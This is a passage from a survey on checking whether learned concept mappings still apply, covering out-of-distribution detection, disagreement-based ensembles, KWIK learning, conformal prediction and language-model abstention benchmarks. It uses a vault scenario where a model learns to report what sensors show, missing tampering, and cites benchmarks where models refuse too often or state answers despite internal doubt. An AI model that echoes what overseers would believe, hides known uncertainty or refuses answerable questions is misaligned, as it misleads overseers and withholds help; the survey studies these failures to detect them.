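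*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that concept shift can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, in which case any score computed from the input alone behaves as before. A detector that uses only the footage would therefore miss a replayed recording of the vault, but one that uses the predictor's activations has a better chance of catching it. Researchers have applied Mahalanobis distance to the activations of "quirky" language models, which they train to answer wrongly in certain contexts.

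A raised score also reveals little about what has gone wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several detectors on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors scored images of butterflies and handwritten digits as very novel. Flipped photographs scored closer to normal, and so did photographs altered with FGSM, a technique for misleading a classifier through small changes to the pixels. A classifier will often still label a flipped truck correctly, whereas FGSM is designed to make it choose the wrong label. A threshold low enough to catch the FGSM images would probably also reject many of the flipped ones.

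### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the standard methods don't even measure whether an input is unfamiliar, in the sense of coming from a different distribution than the training data. Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure how sure the classifier is about which label to choose. Li and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to using a classifier trained only on familiar classes, not to flaws in particular formulas.

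To measure how much of the problem is unavoidable, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. When the oracle confuses the two, the network's features don't contain enough accessible information to separate them. On one difficult set of images, this limitation lowered AUROC by more than 0.05 even for the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

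Most of the remaining loss for vision transformers came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the feature-space directions for Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, illustrates the same trade-off with birds. A detector has to represent beak length to notice a bird with a very long beak, but if it also represents hundreds of other attributes, their ordinary variation hides the unusual beak length. In a simplified model, sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes.

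For d independent features of unit variance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input has a standard deviation of √(2d). Shifting one feature by 3 adds 9 to the squared distance on average. That increase stands out clearly with two features, where it is 4.5 standard deviations, but with 2,000 features it is only one seventh of a standard deviation.

Faulty tests could explain some of the reported failures. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but both the classifier and the detector had been trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. However, a test for this error flagged only one of 24 standard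 benchmark pairs, and that pair is hard for other reasons. Faulty tests therefore can't explain most of what Li and colleagues found. Balachandran's corrected experiments show a similar gap. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels closed the gap.

The more important objection for a concept mapping is that whether an input came from a different distribution is also the wrong question. Some results that Li and colleagues count as errors look better when the aim is to find failed mappings. They criticise confidence scores for flagging familiar photographs that contain several objects. If a photograph shows both a dog and a car, and the mapping must return one label, the correct label is unclear and a flag is reasonable. They also report that confidence scores missed over 95% of examples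 from the SNLI dataset when the model had been trained on another dataset, MultiNLI. In both datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the same three labels. A model that has learned this task may well be right on most of SNLI, in which case a validity check should let those examples through.

Li and colleagues' strongest evidence on this question comes from attempts to improve detection through training. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most tests with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar classes shown in unfamiliar ways. Making a mapping cautious about unfamiliar inputs can therefore shrink the range of inputs on which it holds. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network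 will meet. A network trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", handled bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues conclude that people should decide whether they want a system to flag a change or keep working despite it.

### Looking for the concept behind a label

Some newer methods examine whether a classifier has found the features that normally support its label. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues tested one on medical images. As Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, describe it, the method works as follows:

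1. Train a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's last-layer activations into components.
2. For each class, find the 20 components that are most active on its training images, and combine their directions into one concept direction v.
3. For a new image with activations h, note which class the classifier predicts and replace h with h + βv, where v is that class's direction and β sets the size of the push.
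4. Measure how much the logit of the predicted class rises, and flag the image if the rise is large.

If an image already has the features of its class, its activations point largely along v. The network rescales its activations before computing the logits, so adding more of v has little effect. If the features are missing, adding the same amount of v has a larger effect.

Chhetri and colleagues compared this method with twelve others. The AUROC figures for two of the alternatives are shown for comparison:

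| Images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Concept method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.937 |
| Tissue slides | 0.922 | 0.935 | 0.953 |
| Endoscopy | 0.510 | 0.841 | 0.796 |

The concept method performed best of the thirteen methods on the first two datasets. It did worse on endoscopy, where the classifier had only 2,400 training images. Chhetri and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder learned poorer components there.

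They also asked a clinician to look for patterns in images that strongly activated the same component. These were mixed with unfamiliar images that barely activated it but that the classifier had confidently given the same label. Without knowing which images were which, the clinician found recognisable patterns, such as the opening of the appendix, and picked out the unfamiliar images as lacking the pattern. This makes a flag easier to interpret than a distance alone, because a doctor can see which expected feature is missing. But the researchers chose the unfamiliar images for their low activation, so the exercise does not show how often a missing component means a wrong label.

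The main tests have a similar gap. Every unfamiliar image belonged to a class the classifier did not know, so its label was always wrong, and unfamiliarity coincided perfectly with failure. A better test would add images of known conditions from a new scanner, to see whether the method accepts them, and familiar images that the classifier mislabels, to see whether the method catches the mistakes.

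Recognisable features can also be incidental to a concept. The patterns the clinician identified included faecal staining and bile, which may often accompany a part of the gut without defining it. A clean example could then trigger a false alarm because it lacks an expected feature. Missing a failure is the more serious error for the vault, because a good fake would show every visible feature that a network uses to recognise a diamond.

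## Can uncertainty show where a concept is undetermined?

An unfamiliar input does no harm if the training labels already settle how to classify it, so a more direct check would flag only the inputs whose classification the labels leave open. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call building such a check inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with an old story about a US Army neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The story may be a legend, but they also report a real case from computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bug on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles. The bubbles differed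 because people had prepared the slides for each type on a different day.

### Rules that fit the same labels

Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of rules that a learner can consider. The consistent rules F are those that give the right label yᵢ on every training example xᵢ:

F = { h in H : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }

The disagreement region D is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent rules give different answers:

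D = { x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in F }

Suppose that a rule for "Soviet tank" can use only two facts, the tank's origin and the weather. There are sixteen possible yes-or-no rules, and four of them fit the labels in the story:

| Photograph | Rule: Soviet | Rule: sunny | Rule: Soviet and sunny | Rule: Soviet or sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, sunny (labelled) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
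| American, cloudy (labelled) | no | no | no | no |
| Soviet, cloudy | yes | no | no | yes |
| American, sunny | no | yes | no | yes |

The two unlabelled kinds of photograph make up the disagreement region. If a person labels a cloudy Soviet tank "yes", only "Soviet" and "Soviet or sunny" still fit the labels. A label for a sunny American tank then distinguishes between them.

If H contains the human concept and the labels are correct, the concept is one of the consistent rules. All the consistent rules agree outside D, so any mapping that fits the labels matches the concept there, and a check that flags D misses no failures. The check raises false alarms wherever the chosen mapping is right inside D. It also ignores some harmless novelty. For example, if no rule in H depends on paint colour, the check won't flag a tank for being a new colour.

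This argument depends heavily on the choice of H. If H contains every possible rule, then for any unlabelled photograph some consistent rule gives "yes" and another gives "no", so the check flags every one. If H contains only rules about brightness, they may all classify a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day as American, in which case the check doesn't flag it.

A large H also produces too many questions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends its second week asking programmers about differences in elevation, and asks whether the human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious which question matters more, but the system may have no way to tell.

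### Uncertainty about the rule and noise in the world

A learner can be unsure because several rules fit the data (epistemic uncertainty), or because the world is noisy and even the right rule gives only a probability (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose that each rule h gives a probability p_h(x) that the answer is "yes". The entropy of a probability measures its uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a probability of one half and 0 for certainty. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is a mutual information:

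I(x) = entropy( average of p_h(x) ) − average of entropy( p_h(x) )

Suppose the four tank rules have equal weight and the input is a clear photograph of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. Two rules give "yes" a probability of 1, and two give it a probability of 0. The average probability is one half, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each rule's own entropy is 0, so I is 1 bit. If the photograph is instead so blurred that every rule gives a probability of one half, the average is still one half, but each rule's own entropy is 1 bit, so I is 0. Total uncertainty is the same in both cases, but only in the first does it arise because the labels leave the concept undetermined.

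A high I still doesn't show whether the concept has a value there. The rules disagree about a cloudy Soviet tank, even though it is certainly Soviet. "Top digit" and "bottom digit" disagree in the same way about Armstrong's zero above a one, where the concept is unsettled.

Bayesian methods apply this idea by assigning a probability to every rule, or to every setting of a network's weights. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically give uncertain predictions for a Soviet tank photographed on a cloudy day. The hard part is including the right variables. Large networks also have too many weights to calculate the probabilities exactly, so researchers approximate them by sampling.

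The results depend on the approximation. In Raina and Schmah's test with handwritten digits and foreign characters, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.94, while the entropy of an ordinary network's output had only 0.15. When they trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs instead, the order reversed. On images of textures, mutual information scored 0.56 and the ordinary network's entropy scored 0.96. The Bayesian classifier's total entropy scored 0.97, so the problem was in separating out the epistemic part. The classifier's starting assumptions may have kept every sampled network so close to the same pretrained weights that their predictions differed too little.

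### Ensembles that share a mistake

A deep ensemble is a simpler approximation. Researchers train the same kind of network several times, with different starting weights and a different order of examples, and treat differences between their answers as uncertainty. The method fails if every network learns the same unintended concept.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They used a version in which every training image had a matching background, so "water bird" and "water background" fitted the labels equally well. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An accuracy below 50% on a two-way choice suggests that the networks usually followed the background. Using labelled examples with mismatched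 backgrounds to pick the better network raised the figure only to 36.0%. Neither network, then, had learned much about the birds, and a check for disagreement between them would probably have missed most of the mismatched images.

They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the easiest feature that predicts the labels. The starting weights have little effect on which feature is easiest.

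Ensembles can still help when their members rely on different incidental features. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies a method that combines the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. On unfamiliar data, the combined model was right in many cases where both original models were wrong. The analysis suggests that a larger variety of incidental features weakens the influence of each one. But it's hard to tell whether an ensemble has this variety without knowing what the incidental features are.

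Average accuracy on unfamiliar data is a poor guide because it can hide failures caused by misleading correlations. On many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, and people often conclude that such correlations are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that pooling very different examples can produce this pattern. They searched within the pooled data and found coherent groups of examples on which misleading correlations cause failures.

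### Training hypotheses to disagree

If training won't produce different rules by itself, one can reward it for doing so. DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, gives a network several output layers called heads. It needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled examples from the new setting. Training minimises

(errors of each head on labelled data) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on unlabelled data) + λ₂ × (a penalty for lopsided answers)

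where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. The mutual information is zero when one head's answer gives no clue to another's. Lee and colleagues chose this goal over maximum disagreement because a head could disagree completely just by reversing another head's answers, which would require no new feature. Without the last term, a head could give the same answer to every unlabelled example.

After training, a person labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the head that gets the most right becomes the mapping. With two heads and 16 such labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds images, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Another test used images that each joined a digit to a car or truck, with digit and vehicle perfectly correlated in training. One label was enough to choose the better head in that test.

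*Agree to Disagree (2022)* introduced a similar method, D-BAT, which trains each new hypothesis to fit the labels but disagree with the earlier ones on unfamiliar data. Both methods make an assumption about how often the real concepts differ. If 100 of 1,000 unlabelled images have a mismatched background, "water bird" and "water background" differ on those 100. Two independent heads would differ on about 500 if "yes" and "no" are equally common, and D-BAT pushes for differences on all 1,000. Training therefore penalises the correct pair of concepts and favours heads that disagree on hundreds of images where the concepts agree.

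Armstrong's group addressed this problem as part of its work on concept extrapolation. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share of unlabelled inputs on which the concepts differ the mix rate, r. Their method, ACE, needs only a lower bound on r. It works in repeated steps:

1. Train two heads to fit the labelled data.
2. Find the unlabelled inputs on which the heads already disagree most. The number selected is the lower bound times the number of unlabelled inputs.
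3. Train the heads to disagree more confidently on those inputs, and leave the rest alone.

With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE would push for disagreement on 100 of the 1,000 images, and the correct pair of concepts would not be penalized. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair avoids a penalty whenever the bound is no higher than the true rate for each kind of disagreement. With DivDis, the correct pair avoids a penalty only at the rate that makes the concepts independent, and with D-BAT only when r = 1.

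They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where a few training images do have mismatched backgrounds. This table gives accuracy in per cent, with a lower bound of 0.5 for ACE:

| Method | Type of bird | Type of background | Type of bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

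The background column matters for a validity check. ACE's other head had learned a recognisable human concept, so a disagreement between the heads would usually mean that the bird and the background didn't match. But ACE did poorly across six other datasets when the true mix rate was below the bound. Daniels and colleagues can estimate a suitable bound by trying several and comparing the validation loss (error on held-out data), although they knew the right answers when they chose the cut-off for doing this.

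Most of these experiments measure how accurate the best head is, not whether disagreement flags the right inputs. An experiment by Daniels and colleagues on measurement tampering comes closer to testing a validity check. In "Diamond in a Vault", a small language model learns to predict sensor readings. The sensors are accurate in all the labelled examples. In the unlabelled ones, an agent sometimes tampers with the sensors, and about 10% of apparent successes are fake. ACE trained one head to follow the sensors and the other to disagree with it on some unlabelled examples, but only by answering "no" where the sensors indicated "yes". ACE separated real successes from fake ones with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best method's 0.985, without using the sensor readings on the unlabelled examples.

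This is encouraging for the diamond problem, because a head that follows the sensors resembles the human simulator and the other head resembles the direct translator. But two conditions helped ACE. The researchers knew that tampering only ever makes a bad outcome look good, so they could tell which head to trust. The unlabelled data also contained many cases of tampering, and without them training would not have made the heads disagree.

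Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis and D-BAT are fragile in other ways. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data had an unfavourable mix rate, and by up to 20 points when they replaced the best network and pretraining method with the second best. In one D-BAT experiment, changing the unlabelled data but not the training data lowered a simple network's accuracy from 89% to 55% and raised a more complex network's from 57% to 77%.

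Adding more hypotheses didn't help D-BAT, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.1% with two, three, four and five hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of hypotheses can be diverse and still useless. Suppose that the correct answers for two images are (yes, yes). The hypotheses (yes, no), (no, yes) and (no, no) differ from one another on at least half of the images, but none of them beats guessing. For n images, there can be 2n − 1 such hypotheses. Disagreement finds human concepts only if the network already tends to learn features that people recognise. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can likewise satisfy ACE by disagreeing about something irrelevant.

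### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

Some theorists have looked for guarantees that don't depend on how a network learns. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, bases a procedure on the disagreement region. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as a game. A fixed true rule h* belongs to the class H, and inputs arrive one at a time in any order. For each input, the learner either answers or outputs "don't know". It loses if any answer is wrong by more than ε. After a "don't know", it sees a label. The learner aims never to lose and to abstain only a limited number of times.

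If the class is finite and the labels are noiseless, the learner can answer when all the remaining rules agree and abstain otherwise. After each abstention, the learner receives a label that eliminates at least one rule but never the true one. A learner that starts with N rules therefore makes no errors and abstains at most N − 1 times, which is three times for the four tank rules. If labels are noisy, similar guarantees hold with high probability.

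Unlike most results in machine learning, this one doesn't require new inputs to resemble the old ones. It holds even if the Soviet army learns about the classifier and starts disguising its tanks, as long as the right rule is in H and the labeler can still recognize the disguised tanks.

The limit on abstentions is useful only for simple classes. With a million rules, the learner could abstain 999,999 times. But if h(x) is an unknown weighted sum of d features and labels are exact, the learner can use the check on weighted sums that follows from Lang and Forré's work, and it abstains at most d times.

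If the human concept lies outside H, the guarantee no longer holds. The learner may eliminate rules until those that remain agree on a wrong answer. A variant called agnostic KWIK learning allows for some such cases, but Taylor and colleagues note that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

Another possible assumption is what MIRI calls a "grain of truth". Let P(f) be the probability that an ideally informed learner would give to a rule f, and Q(f) the probability that the real learner gives it. The assumption is that

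Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every f

With k = 1,000, the assumption allows the learner to underestimate a rule's probability by a factor of up to 1,000, but not to rule out anything that might be true. MIRI reported promising early results for learners that receive labels as they go. A concept the learner can't represent would still violate the assumption.

KWIK learning also assumes that the labels it receives are correct. If someone asks the vault's owner about a replayed recording, the owner will probably answer that the diamond is safe. That label would rule out the direct translator and keep the human simulator. Someone therefore has to inspect the vault itself after each abstention, which takes a lot of work when there are many.

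### Rejecting part of a batch

A selective classifier consists of a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it gives an answer. It abstains on everything else. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved the first general guarantee for selective classifiers on arbitrary new inputs. The learner receives n labelled examples from a familiar distribution P and n unlabelled ones from a new distribution Q. With high probability, it achieves

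(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε

where ε is about √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%. When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error shrinks as d/n, which would be 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can generally avoid the slower rate when the distributions differ.

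Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses disagreement directly:

1. Choose a rule h that fits the labelled data.
2. Search for another rule in the class that agrees with h on nearly all the labelled inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rule remains.

The unlabelled data is essential. Suppose the concept is an unknown interval of numbers and every training example is outside it. The interval must then lie in a gap between training examples, but the learner can't tell which one. Rejecting all the gaps would reject nearly every future input, including ordinary ones. With a batch of new inputs, the learner can reject only the gaps that contain more than k of them and answer "no" elsewhere. Since the interval lies inside one gap, the learner makes at most k errors. Without the batch, an adversary could find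 one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it thousands of times. Each copy would look normal on its own, so the learner could detect the attack only by examining the inputs together.

In the vault example, Rejectron might start with the human simulator as h. If the class also contains the direct translator, and the new batch contains many episodes of tampering, Rejectron could find a rule that disagrees with the simulator on those episodes and reject them, without knowing which rule was right. But the guarantee only limits the error rate. With ε = 1% and a batch of 1,000 episodes, it permits ten undetected failures, and one could be enough to lose the diamond.

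The guarantee assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class and stays the same between training and use. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both distributions, errors and rejections can't generally be kept below the order of √η. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, for example, errors and rejections could be around 10%.

The classifier can also abstain very often. The share of new inputs it rejects is at most the share of familiar inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the classifier rejects 1% of familiar inputs and the distance is 0.2, it rejects at most 21% of new ones. If the distance is 1, it could reject all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections may fall unevenly on different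 groups of people, in which case it would be better to collect more varied training data.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Testable learning with distribution shift is a coarser approach, in which the learner accepts or rejects each batch as a whole. It must accept if the new data comes from the training distribution, and its predictions must be accurate whenever it accepts. Early methods compared averages of products of features in the training data and the new data. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that these tests could reject a batch because of a shift much smaller than the permitted error ε. Their tests tolerate shifts about as large as ε.

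They achieve this by removing outliers. If the average square of some polynomial in the features is much larger on the new data than on the training data, most of the new points where the square is very large must be outliers, and the algorithm can discard them without losing many ordinary inputs. The same technique gives faster algorithms for rejecting individual inputs, as Rejectron does. For rules that divide the space with a flat boundary, every earlier method with this guarantee took time exponential in a power of the number of features.

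The new algorithms require training inputs that follow a simple known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, which a language model's activations may not follow. When the correct rule might lie outside the class, the running time for flat boundaries is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error. At an error of 10%, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, so the algorithm is efficient only in theory.

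For a concept outside the class, the error guarantee depends on

λ = min over f in H of (error of f on training data + error of f on new data)

If the rule with the lowest combined error is wrong on 2% of the training data and 8% of the new data, λ is the sum, 10%. No method can guarantee low error on the new data when λ is large, and nobody can calculate λ without labels for that data. A batch could therefore pass the test even though no rule in the class matches the human concept in both settings.

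*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift (2022)* uses disagreement in a more practical test of a batch. It trains classifiers to match the known labels on familiar data but disagree with a given set of labels on the new data. The more they can disagree without losing accuracy on the familiar data, the less the known labels determine how to label the new batch. The test works with ordinary neural networks, but the result again depends on which rules they can easily learn.

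### Sets of plausible answers

Conformal prediction outputs a set of plausible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true answer, even if the underlying model is wrong. In a common version, someone sets aside 99 labelled examples and scores each by how badly the model's prediction fits the true label. For a new input, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the 95th lowest of those 99. If the new example is of the same kind as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time.

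This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning equally probable in any order, but it doesn't require the human concept to belong to a hypothesis class. If the model is poor, the sets become larger. For a yes-or-no concept, a set that contains both answers amounts to an abstention, so a very poor model leads to abstention on most inputs.

Taylor and colleagues point out that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming that all the examples come independently from one distribution. A new kind of tampering violates this assumption. If the human simulator is right on all 99 examples, the conformal sets will mostly contain a single answer, even when a thief replays old footage. Adding tampering to the labelled examples may not solve the problem, because the guarantee holds only on average across episodes. If 5% of all episodes involve tampering, a method could be right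 on every ordinary episode, wrong on every tampered one, and still achieve the guaranteed 95% coverage.

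## Can a language model say that a concept no longer applies?

People can ask a language model about its own answer, which is a more direct check than an ensemble or a formal guarantee. If it classifies a heart-surgery patient as dead, they could ask how confident it is, or whether "dead" has a clear meaning while surgeons are keeping the heart still. The replies are useful only if they tend to differ when the answer is wrong or the question has no answer.

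### How well do models judge their own answers?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers commonly sort the answers by confidence into B groups of equal size and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = (1/B) Σ_b | average confidence in group b − share correct in group b |

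If 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% and 70 are right, and another 100 have an average confidence of 60% and 60 are right, the calibration error is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1. Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.5 for detecting wrong answers.

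In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to options roughly matched how often those options were correct. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and worked better when the model also saw several other answers it had written to the same question.

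They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, a model could partly predict which arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems it would get right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. Self-assessment is therefore also a learned mapping that holds only within a certain range of tasks.

In the same study, replacing one of the options with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. This result is more directly relevant to concepts that no longer apply, because a model needs to give a similar answer when no value of a concept fits the situation.

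Kadavath and colleagues note that asking a model whether an answer is true amounts to asking whether it is correct "according to humans". If people label the diamond as safe because the camera shows old footage, a model could be perfectly calibrated to their labels and still be confidently wrong about the diamond.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A user who can't see a model's internal probabilities can ask it to state its confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make stated confidence too high, and that models may fail to abstain even when they report doubt. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities of the words in its answer.

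Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

If someone asks a model ten times who designed a bridge, and it names one engineer five times, another three times and a third twice, the semantic entropy of its answers is 1.49 bits. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers named the same engineer, even if the wording differed. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to a single claim by sorting 25 sampled answers into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

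*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulation, in which a model makes something up. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. A model that has learned to simulate human judgments would answer all ten times that the diamond is safe. If a model always classifies Armstrong's stacked digits by the top one, its entropy is zero even though the labels didn't determine which digit counts.

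### Admitting that a fact is missing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models can't search for answers, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

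incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, although both models answered 39% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, each model would fail to get 610 fully right, so Grok 4 would give about 390 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 494.

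Knowing more facts doesn't ensure a low rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49%.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining too often, since one that refused every question would score 0%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined much more often. Three other models declined about half of the questions or more, which would make them safer but much less useful.

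These tests measure how models handle missing facts, which is only a proxy for how they handle concepts that no longer apply. Every question in AA-Omniscience should have exactly one correct answer, and its designers rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but it excludes cases where a concept is unsettled. A model could learn to answer "I don't know" when it can't recall a date without learning to detect questions that make no sense.

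### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that don't permit a definite answer. They divide these into six categories:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has established the answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
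- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary detail is missing, such as a dog's weight when the owner asks how much of a drug to give it.
- **Underspecified intent:** it is unclear what the user is asking.

Some failures of concepts fit these categories. Asking for "the temperature" of a gas whose two halves differ by 60 K involves a false premise. Asking "Is it hot up there?" about the upper atmosphere has an underspecified intent, because the everyday notion of heat has split into two. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it explains the problem or expresses uncertainty, so a model doesn't have to say "I don't know".

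The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Making models larger had almost no effect. False premises, subjective questions and missing details were persistent problems even for Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average.

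Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics, where reasoning training improves accuracy. The researchers made some problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy but generally did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it. A likely cause is that the training rewards definite, checkable answers and does little to reward pointing out that a problem has none.

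The comparison covers only two pairs of models, both much older than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the drop may no longer apply. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to state it. In such cases, a validity check that reads the reasoning or the activations could catch failures that don't show in the final answer. Reading the reasoning also produced more false alarms, partly because some models learn to express doubt routinely. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without many extra false alarms.

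The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. It may therefore help to ask whether a concept applies before asking for its value. However, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent success was general caution.

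Neither *PhantomBench* nor *AbstentionBench* focuses on cases where the meaning of an ordinary concept is unsettled, such as "dead" during the first heart operations. The subjective questions come closest, but they depend on a person's viewpoint or experience, not on how far a concept extends. A more direct test could use cases on which people disagree even when they know all the facts. Researchers could then check whether models explain the ambiguity or confidently choose one side.

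### Describing another network's activations

A model's own answer may leave out information in its activations, so researchers have trained other models to describe those activations. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. It is a flexible concept mapping because the questions can mention any human concept.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation vector v into the oracle at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own activation is h:

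h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

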